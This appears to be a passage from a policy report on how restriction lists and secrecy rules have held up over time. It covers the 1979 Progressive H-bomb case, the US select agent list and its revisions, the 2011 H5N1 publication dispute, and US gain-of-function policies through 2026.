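The government had met much stronger resistance in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine maintained that everything in the article was already public. Robert Warren, the federal judge who heard the case, thought Morland had added something by combining the facts. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), he wrote that Morland had needed enough expertise to recognise which information was relevant, and had either asked the right questions or guessed correctly.

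On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, said he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could so easily uncover such an important secret. The magazine refused the offer, and the government sued on 8 March. Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

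The government conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that public facts can become dangerous when someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them. The physicist Hans Bethe stated in an affidavit for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the article. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it might save a medium-sized country from pursuing dead ends. He noted that only five countries had the weapon, 26 years after the first American test.

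Warren reasoned that if he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the error. He chose the restriction because a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Most early secrecy rests on this reasoning. Its weakness is that a sufficiently terrible outcome can justify almost any restriction unless someone also estimates how much publication would make that outcome more likely. Warren found that publication could "materially reduce" the time some countries needed, but did not say by how much.

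The claim that the design was secret soon weakened. Both sides agreed that the government had mistakenly declassified a report containing all the essential ideas. That report and a second one had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. A Milwaukee newspaper sent a reporter to public libraries and published the results on 30 April and 1 May. A scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory wrote to Bethe about relevant material that a Soviet physicist had disclosed in 1976. The government kept that letter secret until May 2001, and Morland (2002) later published it.

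Warren refused to lift the injunction on 15 June. He ruled that the accidental release had not legally put the reports in the public domain, and that he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. He dismissed the newspaper articles as speculation. His distinction between a guess and an official confirmation was sensible, since a bomb designer would value knowing which of many published ideas was correct. But the lawsuit also provided some confirmation. The magazine had asked officials to check the article, and by going to court to suppress it they revealed that Morland was largely right.

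On 16 September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, about the hydrogen bomb. The next day the Justice Department said it would drop its cases against *The Progressive* and a student newspaper in California, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The magazine published Morland's article in November.

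The correction lag in this case depends on which publication counts as proof that the secret was already public. The lag was one day from Hansen's letter, about four and a half months from the first Milwaukee article, and several years from the reports on the library shelves. These figures all measure the time until the court case ended. Officials declassified only one sentence on the central idea that year, so most of the information had received no official correction.

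### Secret from the moment of creation

The government's legal theory in 1979 was that some information is "born classified". *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explains that the government did not have to show that an official had ever classified Morland's information or that anyone had leaked it. The information only had to fit the definition of Restricted Data, and the publisher had to have reason to believe that the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

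The case for this doctrine is that a bomb design is equally dangerous whether a government physicist or an amateur works it out. If the rule protected only government documents, every independent discovery could circulate while officials considered what to do. Secrecy by default lets them decide before publication. The centrifuge is the best example in the doctrine's favour, because the commission reacted only after open research had shown that the machine worked.

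The main objection rests on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren said that case was different because the Papers were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied.

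A further, practical objection is that outsiders cannot consult the classification guides, so they may not know when their own work counts as secret. Warren held that the law was not too vague to enforce against *The Progressive*, but by then officials had told the magazine exactly which passages they objected to, a warning that an inventor working alone does not get.

Higher courts have not settled the matter. The government abandoned the *Progressive* case before an appeals court could rule, and nobody challenged the SILEX decision. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses the Atomic Energy Act as a possible model for classifying AI research. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat such a scheme as a prior restraint and to demand proof of a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. Warren thought a nearly complete account of one weapon met that standard. It would be much harder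 to meet for a general research method that might contribute to some later danger.

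## The United States list of dangerous pathogens and toxins

The select agent list is public, so microbiologists, unlike inventors working on nuclear technology, can look up what the government restricts. Listing an agent also differs from the nuclear restrictions in that it requires laboratories to register before they possess, use or transfer the agent, but does not make research on it secret.

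Officials have published the list since 1996 and have explained many of their changes to it, so it is better than the nuclear record for estimating the retention and coverage rates.

### Who keeps the list and how they choose

Congress ordered the first list in 1996, a year after Larry Wayne Harris bought plague bacteria by mail. Laboratories exchanging human pathogens did not have to register at the time, according to a history by the Federal Select Agent Program, the joint federal office that now runs the system. The list appeared as an appendix to *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996), a rule from the health department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The rule covered only transfers between laboratories, so a scientist could still keep a listed pathogen without telling anyone.

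That changed after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001. Congress extended the controls to possession and use, and gave the agriculture department similar powers over animal and plant diseases. The CDC now regulates agents that threaten people, APHIS regulates those that threaten animals or crops, and the two jointly regulate "overlap" agents, such as anthrax, that threaten people and livestock.

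The health department must consider an agent's effect on people, how contagious it is and how it spreads, whether treatments and vaccines work, and anything else the secretary thinks appropriate. The department explained in the Federal Register that, for the latest review, CDC staff broke these criteria into 15 factors, including the death rate, stability in air, ease of production and the difficulty of cleaning up afterwards. Congress set no weights for the criteria, so two careful officials could apply them to the same bacterium and disagree.

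The review is due every two years but can take much longer. The latest began in March 2020, when the CDC and APHIS (2020) invited comments on the list, and ended with final rules in December 2024. A committee of federal scientists met seven times in 2020 to consider the comments on the health department's part of the list, but the department did not publish its proposals until January 2024.

Tier 1, the stricter class, dates from 2012. President Obama had ordered officials to identify the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. The health department named 11, including smallpox, Ebola, plague and anthrax. The agriculture department added the viruses that cause foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest, a cattle plague, in a separate Federal Register rule (2012). Laboratories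 holding a Tier 1 agent must assess staff before giving them access, keep monitoring them and meet higher standards of physical security.

### How the list grew and shrank

| Date | Entries | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 36 | First list takes effect, covering human pathogens and toxins |
| 2003 | about 80 | Animal and plant agents join after the 2001 attacks |
| October 2005 | no count | Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus added |
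| December 2012 | 66 | Three viruses added, 13 human or overlap agents removed or excluded, Tier 1 created |
| 2020 | 67 | *Bacillus cereus* biovar *anthracis*, an anthrax-like bacterium, added in 2016 |
| April 2023 | 68 | SARS/SARS-CoV-2 chimeras added in November 2021 |
| January 2025 | 63 | Five agents removed |
| Late 2026 | 63 | No change to the list found |

The totals for 2023 and 2025 come from numbered lists by HHS and USDA. The totals for 2012 and 2020 are the 2023 total minus later additions. The 2003 figure is less exact. The Scientist's *US amends select agent regs* described the list at the time as "80 or so" agents, and the count depends on whether one counts a group of related viruses once or several times.

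Most of the list's growth after 2001 came from a wider definition of harm. The first list had no purely agricultural entries because the agriculture department had no comparable authority. Adding African swine fever or a rice disease later therefore does not show whether officials in 1996 had misjudged its danger.

The 2012 cuts are better evidence of misjudgement. Officials had listed epsilon toxin, a product of the bacterium *Clostridium perfringens*, partly because small injections killed rodents. They later reported in the Federal Register that they had found no known human cases and no toxicity data from humans or other primates. They had proposed keeping the toxin but changed their minds after scientists sent in data. They had also planned to keep Shiga toxins, which are hard to produce in quantity, and *Rickettsia rickettsii*, which causes Rocky Mountain spotted fever, until commenters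 persuaded them to drop both.

Five of the 13 changes narrowed an entry. For example, "Conotoxins" once covered several hundred thousand snail-venom compounds. Most of these are harmless to people, and one is an approved painkiller. Officials later limited the entry to short, paralytic conotoxins.

### Retention and coverage

The first row below uses only the 44 entries on the January 2025 list that the health department regulates, alone or jointly, because including the agricultural agents would distort the comparison with the first list. The other rows use the whole list and Tier 1.

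| Comparison | Retention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Human agents, 1997 to January 2025 | 28/36 = 78% | 35/44 = 80% |
| Whole list, December 2012 to January 2025 | 61/66 = 92% | 61/63 = 97% |
| Tier 1, December 2012 to January 2025 | 13/13 = 100% | 13/15 = 87% |

Officials have removed eight of the 36 original entries set out in the Code of Federal Regulations. Three were toxins: aflatoxins, epsilon toxin and Shiga toxin. The others were *Rickettsia rickettsii*, the fungus *Coccidioides immitis*, yellow fever virus, the viruses that cause hantavirus pulmonary syndrome, and a single entry for three species of *Brucella*. Officials have also narrowed six of the remaining entries, including conotoxins and the eastern and Venezuelan equine encephalitis viruses. The list therefore retains 28 of its original entries (78%), or 22 (61%) counting only those that keep their original breadth.

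The first list lacked nine of today's human agents. Eight are viruses: Nipah, monkeypox, Chapare, Lujo, SARS coronavirus, the SARS chimeras, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and variola minor, the milder form of smallpox. The ninth is *Bacillus cereus* biovar *anthracis*. The drafters could have named monkeypox and variola minor, which doctors already knew. Six of the others were still undiscovered, and nobody had a live copy of the 1918 influenza virus. Excluding those seven raises coverage to 35 of the 37 agents the drafters could have named, or 95%.

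All nine toxins on the 2025 list were also on the first one. In 28 years officials removed three toxins and added none. This might be expected, since these poisons have long been known and are well studied, whereas new viruses keep appearing and biologists can now make some of them.

The figures for the whole list since 2012 reflect five removals and two additions. Officials removed the three *Brucella* species, African horse sickness virus and *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, a mould that attacks maize. They added the anthrax-like *Bacillus* and the SARS chimeras. They removed nothing from Tier 1 and added Nipah virus and the same *Bacillus* to it.

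### Three late additions

In October 2005, scientists published their work reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Officials added the reconstructed virus to the list later that month, about as fast as regulators can make a rule. But the virus's genetic sequence was already public, and the listing could control only the virus and the genetic material from which someone could grow it.

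The health department took far longer to propose listing the SARS virus. The epidemic of 2002–03 reached 29 countries, with more than 8,000 cases and 774 deaths. At least 13 people then caught the virus through laboratory accidents, six directly and seven from contact with others. The department did not propose the listing until July 2009, and all ten comments it received opposed the proposal. Universities, companies and public health laboratories argued that the paperwork would drive expert researchers away and leave the public less safe.

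The department listed the virus anyway in October 2012. It cited the lack of vaccines and proven treatments, and said few people would be immune because SARS no longer circulated. Most of that had been clear for years. The department counted 119 institutions that held the virus. Of these, 42 were outside the select agent system, though only 38 of the 42 seemed likely to have SARS virus or its RNA. The nine-year lag therefore left dozens of institutions holding material that officials later decided needed guarding. The objectors' prediction about research may also have been right. The department responded by citing the danger of the virus and did not estimate how much work would stop.

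In November 2021, officials restricted SARS chimeras, which are viruses made by deliberately inserting SARS virulence genes into SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. They took comments only after imposing the restriction. The Federal Select Agent Program's *What's New* (2021) called immediate oversight "essential". Laboratories had 30 days to declare any such virus and 90 days to register. Making one also became a restricted experiment, which needs advance approval. SARS-CoV-2 itself has never been on the list, and restricting a virus that was already infecting people worldwide would have achieved little.

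The chimeras have no correction lag, because officials were trying to prevent a harm that had not happened. They acted quickly, and the law had allowed a faster route for SARS all along, which suggests that the nine years it took were a choice.

The treatment of older influenza strains is harder to understand. During the 2024 review, a commenter asked why the H2N2 strain behind the 1957 pandemic was not a select agent. That subtype stopped circulating in people in 1968, so most people alive today have never been exposed to it. The same lack of exposure was one of the arguments for listing SARS. The department made no change and gave no reason specific to H2N2. Better drugs and vaccines exist for influenza than for SARS, which may explain the difference.

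### The slow removal of *Brucella*

*Brucella* bacteria cause brucellosis, a disease mostly of cattle, pigs and goats. People catch it from animals or unpasteurised milk. *B. suis* was one of the first biological weapons the United States developed, in the 1950s. All three listed species had been on the list from the start.

In January 2016 the health department proposed removing *Brucella* species from the list, along with three other agents. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2016) proposed its own amendments. A year later officials left the list as it was. They raised the question again in March 2020. The health department received 335 comments, of which 325 favoured removing at least one species. Of these, 286 concerned *B. abortus*, the cattle species, and asked for easier research on livestock vaccines and tests. The removal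 took effect on 16 January 2025, nine years after the first proposal.

While APHIS stressed the research argument, the health department gave medical reasons: untreated brucellosis kills 1–2% of identified patients, antibiotics work, and people almost never infect one another. Doctors had known all this for a long time. If the delay in correcting the list is counted from when this evidence became available, it is therefore longer than nine years, and arguably as long as the list's whole history. The department did not say that the first judgment had been wrong, but its account of the disease is hard to reconcile with a "severe threat".

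In comments on the 2024 proposal, individuals and animal health groups said that keeping *Brucella* on the list discouraged people from entering the field and held back work on diagnostic tests and vaccine delivery. State veterinarians, state agriculture departments and livestock associations complained that existing tests gave false positives that threatened livestock businesses. APHIS conceded that its regulations "limit the amount and types of research" on countermeasures. These accounts come mainly from people who wanted the rules removed, and nobody seems to have measured how many studies or vaccines were lost. The number of registered institutions of all kinds fell from 521 in 2003 to 234 in 2022, but the number of people with approved access rose from 7,636 to 8,516 over roughly the same period, so work may have moved into fewer, larger laboratories.

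The few people who objected to removing *Brucella* from the list in 2020 were worried about laboratory workers. *Brucella* infects at low doses, and one commenter called it the infection most often reported among clinical laboratory workers. The objectors warned that hospitals might stop reporting exposures and that state laboratories might stop confirming samples, leaving hospital staff to do that work with poorer equipment. The health department agreed that the infectious dose is low, but replied that clinical staff handle unidentified samples whether or not *Brucella* is listed, and that states could go on testing.

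The record of regulated laboratories gives both sides a little support. Of almost 3,600 releases reported since 2003, only three made anyone ill. One of those three involved *Brucella melitensis*, so accidents with it can cause illness, but the illness did not spread. None of the 37 comments on the 2024 proposal opposed removal.

### What the 2024 review changed, and what it dropped

In the same review, the health department proposed removing the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1 while keeping the toxin itself there. Nine commenters agreed and three disagreed. In its final decision, published in the Federal Register, the department accepted that the bacteria "do not meet the standard of Tier 1" but kept them there because staff would have struggled to tell when in an experiment the ordinary rules stopped applying and the toxin's stricter rules began.

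Tier 1's perfect retention rate thus includes an entry that officials no longer think belongs on the merits. They had a decent reason to keep it, since the bacteria make the toxin and one set of rules is easier to follow than two. But anyone reading only the list would assume officials still held their original view.

They also dropped a plan to rename monkeypox virus "Mpox virus (clade I)", after the more dangerous of its two main branches. Routine tests often do not identify the branch, so a laboratory with a positive sample might not have known whether the rules applied. Under the wording they kept, a monkeypox sample counts as a select agent until someone shows that it belongs to the milder branch.

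Officials never proposed some of the changes raised in the 2020 notice. They had asked about delisting the bacteria that cause Q fever and epidemic typhus, a weakened strain of anthrax, and the remaining types of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, but they kept them all. They also declined to add four hantaviruses because these seldom pass between people and are difficult to grow. The first list had included the hantaviruses that cause pulmonary syndrome, but officials dropped them after 2001, so the later review confirmed an earlier removal.

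Officials doubled the quantity of conotoxin a researcher may hold without registering, from 100 to 200 milligrams, after modelling by the Department of Homeland Security showed it to be about as lethal as toxins with much higher limits. They admitted that they had "inadvertently" left this increase out of their previous revision, and the undisputed mistake took most of a decade to fix.

Officials moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1, although nine of the ten comments objected. Eight objectors said officials had not shown why Nipah should move when other viruses needing the same maximum containment did not. The department cited a death rate of 40–100%, a low infectious dose, spread between people and lasting brain damage in survivors. These are strong reasons for strict control, but they only partly answer the objectors, who wanted a comparison with the other viruses.

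The studies officials cited on transmission between people were not new either. They date from 2007 to 2014, and several came out before officials drew up the first Tier 1 list in 2012. Moving Nipah to Tier 1 at least cost little, because every institution registered to hold it already held another Tier 1 agent and had the security in place.

### Whether a list of names can keep up

A commenter in the 2024 review argued that using a list was out of date because lists name known organisms, while future threats may be engineered, accidental or undiscovered. The commenter wanted a "tiered, risk-based program" that would consider how easily an agent spreads. The department replied that it already considers contagiousness and that it could not abandon the list because Congress requires one. It said it might consider more tiers at the next review.

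The coverage figures partly support the critic, because most of the human agents missing from the first list were unknown when officials wrote it. A government can add a new virus after finding it, but adding SARS took nine years. Another commenter pointed out that scientists can now build viruses from their genetic code and asked officials to regulate the genetic parts as well. The department agreed that dangerous agents are becoming easier to synthesize and promised to study the risk, but it made no changes.

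The critics understate how much the rules already cover beyond named agents. The current Code of Federal Regulations covers genetic material that can produce an infectious listed virus, genes for the active forms of listed toxins, and genetically modified versions of listed agents. Officials also replaced "Ebola virus" with the genus name *Ebolavirus*, so that the rules cover any new species taxonomists place in that genus, and the chimera entry describes a kind of manipulation. The rules still don't cover an engineered organism that contains nothing derived from a listed one, or a natural virus that nobody has yet assessed.

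The main argument for listing agents by name is that people can follow and enforce the list. A laboratory manager or an inspector can check a freezer inventory against it. Under a rule against "dangerous organisms", both would have to guess which organisms counted, and a prosecutor would have to prove danger in each case. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that the separate 2026 federal policy on risky pathogen research was too vague to clarify what the government would fund.

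Names cause problems too. When the health department replaced the first list, a criminal law still relied on the old one, as HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) noted. Laboratories also lose track of what they hold. Since 2003 they have reported at least 100 "discoveries" of select agents they were not registered to have, many left behind by departed colleagues and some under obsolete names.

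Those discoveries prompted the main change to the programme's paperwork since the 2025 removals. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws, reports that on 8 September 2026 the agencies proposed a dedicated form for reporting them. Laboratories currently use a form designed for thefts, losses and releases. The agencies took comments until 9 November.

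## Dual-use biology: the bird flu papers and the changing definition of research of concern

The select agent rules let registered scientists choose what they study and publish, apart from a few experiments that need advance approval. Separate US policies deal with the research itself. They cover dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm, and gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Officials wrote nearly all of these policies after a 2011 dispute over two unpublished papers on bird flu.

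### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but by 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. By then, two teams had produced altered H5N1 viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in influenza research. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Both teams wanted to learn how the virus might adapt to people in nature. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for the work.

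The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In autumn 2011 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel of experts, how much of them to publish. The members unanimously recommended restricting both papers, according to official statements reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wanted the journals to publish the general conclusion, that H5N1 could become transmissible among mammals, but omit the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. They judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

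The health department agreed and published the advice on 20 December 2011. The advice did not bind the authors or the journals, but the journals held the papers back. Officials also promised a secure way to give the missing details to people who needed them for public health. A month later, the two teams and other H5N1 researchers suspended the most disputed experiments for 60 days.

The plan depended on a secure channel that did not yet exist. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, including researchers involved in the work and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security and concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for sending the details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. Some participants also doubted that the cuts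 would hide much, since the teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. US and Dutch limits on exporting sensitive information were another obstacle, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for publication of the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper once he had clarified some scientific points.

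### What had changed, and who disagreed

In a short public statement, the NSABB (2012) said that additional information had changed its "risk/benefit calculation". NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives more detailed reasoning. The researchers had clarified their results, and most board members now concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so they thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They still wanted Fouchier to leave out anything that would help someone make a virus with both properties.

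The benefits also looked larger than before, because new information about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild suggested that knowing particular mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he thought a better understanding of these public health implications had influenced the board. Board members also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information, which could damage the cooperation that influenza monitoring depends on.

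Only the clarified results are relevant to how dangerous the papers were. Members could have kept the same estimate of the danger and still changed sides because they expected more benefit from publication or because limited sharing had proved impractical. We cannot tell from the vote how many did.

The six dissenters read the same revised manuscript as the majority but disagreed with them about what it contained. To the dissenters, Fouchier's altered viruses appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain and could spread between ferrets, so the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They considered Kawaoka's paper less directly usable and voted to publish it. They also doubted the promised benefits. Viruses might evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, so concentrating on the published mutations could distract health officials from more important ones. The dissenters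 also thought existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible influenza virus before it had spread.

One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, blamed the way officials had run the meeting. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes his leaked letter to NIH. (Osterholm directed the centre that publishes CIDRAP.) He believed NIH had designed the agenda to produce the outcome it got, though he did not suggest a sinister motive. The experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research themselves, so they had a stake in the board's decision. Nobody doing frontline H5N1 monitoring spoke, and he called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. Fouchier also told the meeting about a further, unpublished result, which Osterholm expected to restart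 the same argument.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, rejected these charges in a letter reported in CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that members had received the draft agenda eight days before the meeting, and that her staff could find no comment on it from Osterholm. Officials from the US agriculture department and WHO had represented the people who monitor the virus, and many members had told her the briefing was thorough. The board members were experts chosen for their impartiality, she added, and most had judged that the papers would not directly enable misuse. She answered the complaint about procedure better than the one about expertise, because she didn't say whether anyone without a stake in such research had assessed how hard it would be to copy.

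In April, Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the health secretary accepted the board's new advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The advice to withhold the details had lasted 101 days. Its withdrawal meets even the strict definition of a reversal, because officials lifted the restriction on these papers without replacing it. Patterson objected that the board had assessed new manuscripts, not reconsidered the old ones. Her point is fair for the viruses' properties, which the researchers had clarified. But the problems with limited sharing did not depend on any revision. In 2011 the board could already have asked whether anyone could run a secure channel, and whether it was worth hiding methods that specialists knew.

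No one is publicly known to have misused either paper since. This only weakly supports the majority, because a dissenter could have thought misuse unlikely in any given decade but still too terrible to risk.

### Seven kinds of experiment, then fifteen agents

The idea that some experiments deserve a security review is older than the bird flu dispute. In 2004 a National Research Council committee proposed it in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a report the board later cited. The committee named seven kinds of experiment, those that would:

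- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen more transmissible
- change the range of hosts a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The bird flu work fits at least two of these descriptions, transmissibility and host range, so the committee had foreseen the problem seven years earlier. But the board's review began only after both teams had finished their experiments and written them up. Board members complained that earlier definitions of research of concern were vague and had too few concrete examples. In March 2012 they urged officials to identify such work early, because once a manuscript exists, the only choice left is whether to publish it.

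The government issued its first policy for doing so on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting. The policy applied to research that the government conducted or funded, but only if the project involved one of 15 agents and toxins and scientists expected it to produce one of seven effects. The 15 were the 13 that officials would place in Tier 1 of the select agent list later that year, plus highly pathogenic bird flu and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus.

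Five of the seven effects closely follow the 2004 list, a coverage rate of 71% by entry. The policy combined resistance to treatment and escape from detection into one entry. It dropped the weapons entry, although it mentioned making an agent more stable or easier to disseminate. The two new effects were making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. The second addition may reflect the reconstruction of the 1918 virus in 2005, after the committee reported.

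The fixed list of agents made more difference than the revised effects. The 2004 committee's list described kinds of experiments involving any microbe, so it covered work like the 2001 mousepox experiment. The 2012 policy did not cover that work because mousepox was not one of its 15 agents.

The policy gave funding agencies 60 days to count the projects that met both conditions and 90 days to report which ones were of concern. An agency could ask the scientists on those projects to redesign the experiment, add security or plan carefully what to publish. If these measures were not enough, it could request cuts to a paper, classify the research or stop funding it. A second policy, issued in September 2014 and effective a year later, covered the same agents and effects but made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying their own projects of concern.

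### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for some gain-of-function research while it considered the risks and benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) attributes this pause to the bird flu dispute and to unrelated safety incidents in government laboratories. The pause covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route.

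The pause exempted tests of natural strains unless scientists expected the tests to strengthen the virus, and the head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. Follow-up letters clarified some cases, but the Congressional Research Service could not determine which of 36 initial projects had ultimately stopped.

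The 2012 list of 15 agents included neither the SARS virus nor the MERS virus, but within three years officials wanted to control both. The drafters had little excuse for omitting SARS, which the health department was about to make a select agent. They could not have listed MERS, because doctors first identified it later in 2012.

The White House issued guidance for a permanent review process in January 2017, and the pause ended when the health department adopted its own framework that December. The framework covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning pathogens that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death, and whose transmissibility or virulence scientists had increased. It did not list specific organisms. Natural strains did not count as enhanced, nor did strains that scientists produced during surveillance or vaccine development.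 Research covered by the framework could still receive funding after a departmental review. The Congressional Research Service notes that no other federal agency released such a process.

A dispute over coronavirus research in China shows how much such a definition leaves to interpretation. NIH had funded a study by the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Scientists combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and found that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Critics argue that the pause should have covered this work and that the health department should later have reviewed it under the 2017 framework. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the scientists had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither policy applied.

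The disagreement is about whether a new combination of viruses is always an enhancement or only counts as one if it outperforms the original. It became much more bitter after COVID-19 appeared. In December 2024, the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the pandemic had probably begun with a laboratory or research accident, while the minority considered both a natural origin and an accident plausible.

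### A policy withdrawn the day before it began

In May 2024 the White House published a policy to replace the separate rules on dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens. The policy set out two categories of research. The first covered work on any select agent, and on many other high-risk pathogens, if the work could produce any of nine effects. The second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and required closer review. Institutions had a year to prepare before the policy took effect on 6 May 2025.

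On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also directed agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to end federal funding for such work in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. It defined the research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", and listed results much like those in the earlier policies. The order came less than four months after a change of president, which suggests that it reflected a lower tolerance for risk more than a discovery about any pathogen.

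The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes the confusion that followed. On 7 May, NIH announced that it would stop accepting new applications for the research the order described. It also withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy, which universities had used to build their procedures. Two days later, no other federal agency had told its researchers what to do, and it was unclear whether the older policies still applied.

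NIH issued a second notice on 18 June. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH would terminate dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend all other such projects at least until the new policy arrived. NIH also required every grant holder to review ongoing research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

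The replacement was due in early September 2025, but the United States Government (2026) did not approve it until 20 July 2026 and published it eight days later. It bans federal funding for research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven results. Projects that could produce such a result may go ahead only if an independent board finds they fall outside the ban.

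The seven banned results are almost word for word the seven effects of 2012, so by headings alone, the 2012 list has retention and coverage rates of 100%. But the new policy is no longer limited to projects involving one of 15 agents. It covers any microorganism or biological toxin, among other materials, that can harm a living thing, spoil food or supplies, or damage natural resources. The drafters also removed a phrase that had excused work on overcoming immunity if it had a clinical or agricultural justification. They replaced it with a footnote that allows for weighing the value of medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Another footnote adds mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

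| Version | Newly included | Dropped or left out | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 report | Seven kinds of experiment | Starting point | Advice only |
| March 2012 policy | Two more effects; checks by funding agencies | Organisms outside a list of 15; the separate weapons entry | 13 years, to May 2025 |
| September 2014 policy | Checks by universities and other institutions | Nothing | 9 years 7 months, from September 2015 to May 2025 |
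| October 2014 pause | SARS and MERS viruses; all influenza viruses | Nothing, as the 2012 policy continued | 3 years 2 months |
| December 2017 framework | Any enhanced pathogen likely to cause a pandemic | The general halt on funding | 7 years 5 months, to May 2025 |
| May 2024 policy | All select agents and many other pathogens; nine effects | The separate dual-use and pandemic policies | No clear period |
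| May 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin; stricter limits on foreign research | Funding after review, during the suspension | 19 months so far |
| July 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent; mirror organisms | Agent lists; funding after review for banned work | 4½ months since approval, with guidance pending |

The end dates for the 2012, 2014 and 2017 policies are approximate. The 2024 policy was due to replace all three on 6 May 2025, but the government did not formally replace all four until July 2026.

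Researchers were still waiting for detailed rules in late 2026. One passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, until mid-January 2027, and another gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, uses the shorter period and keeps the flagged projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. No NIH guidance appears to be public yet. Some projects have therefore been on hold for well over a year under a definition that officials have not fully explained.

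### Organisms or results

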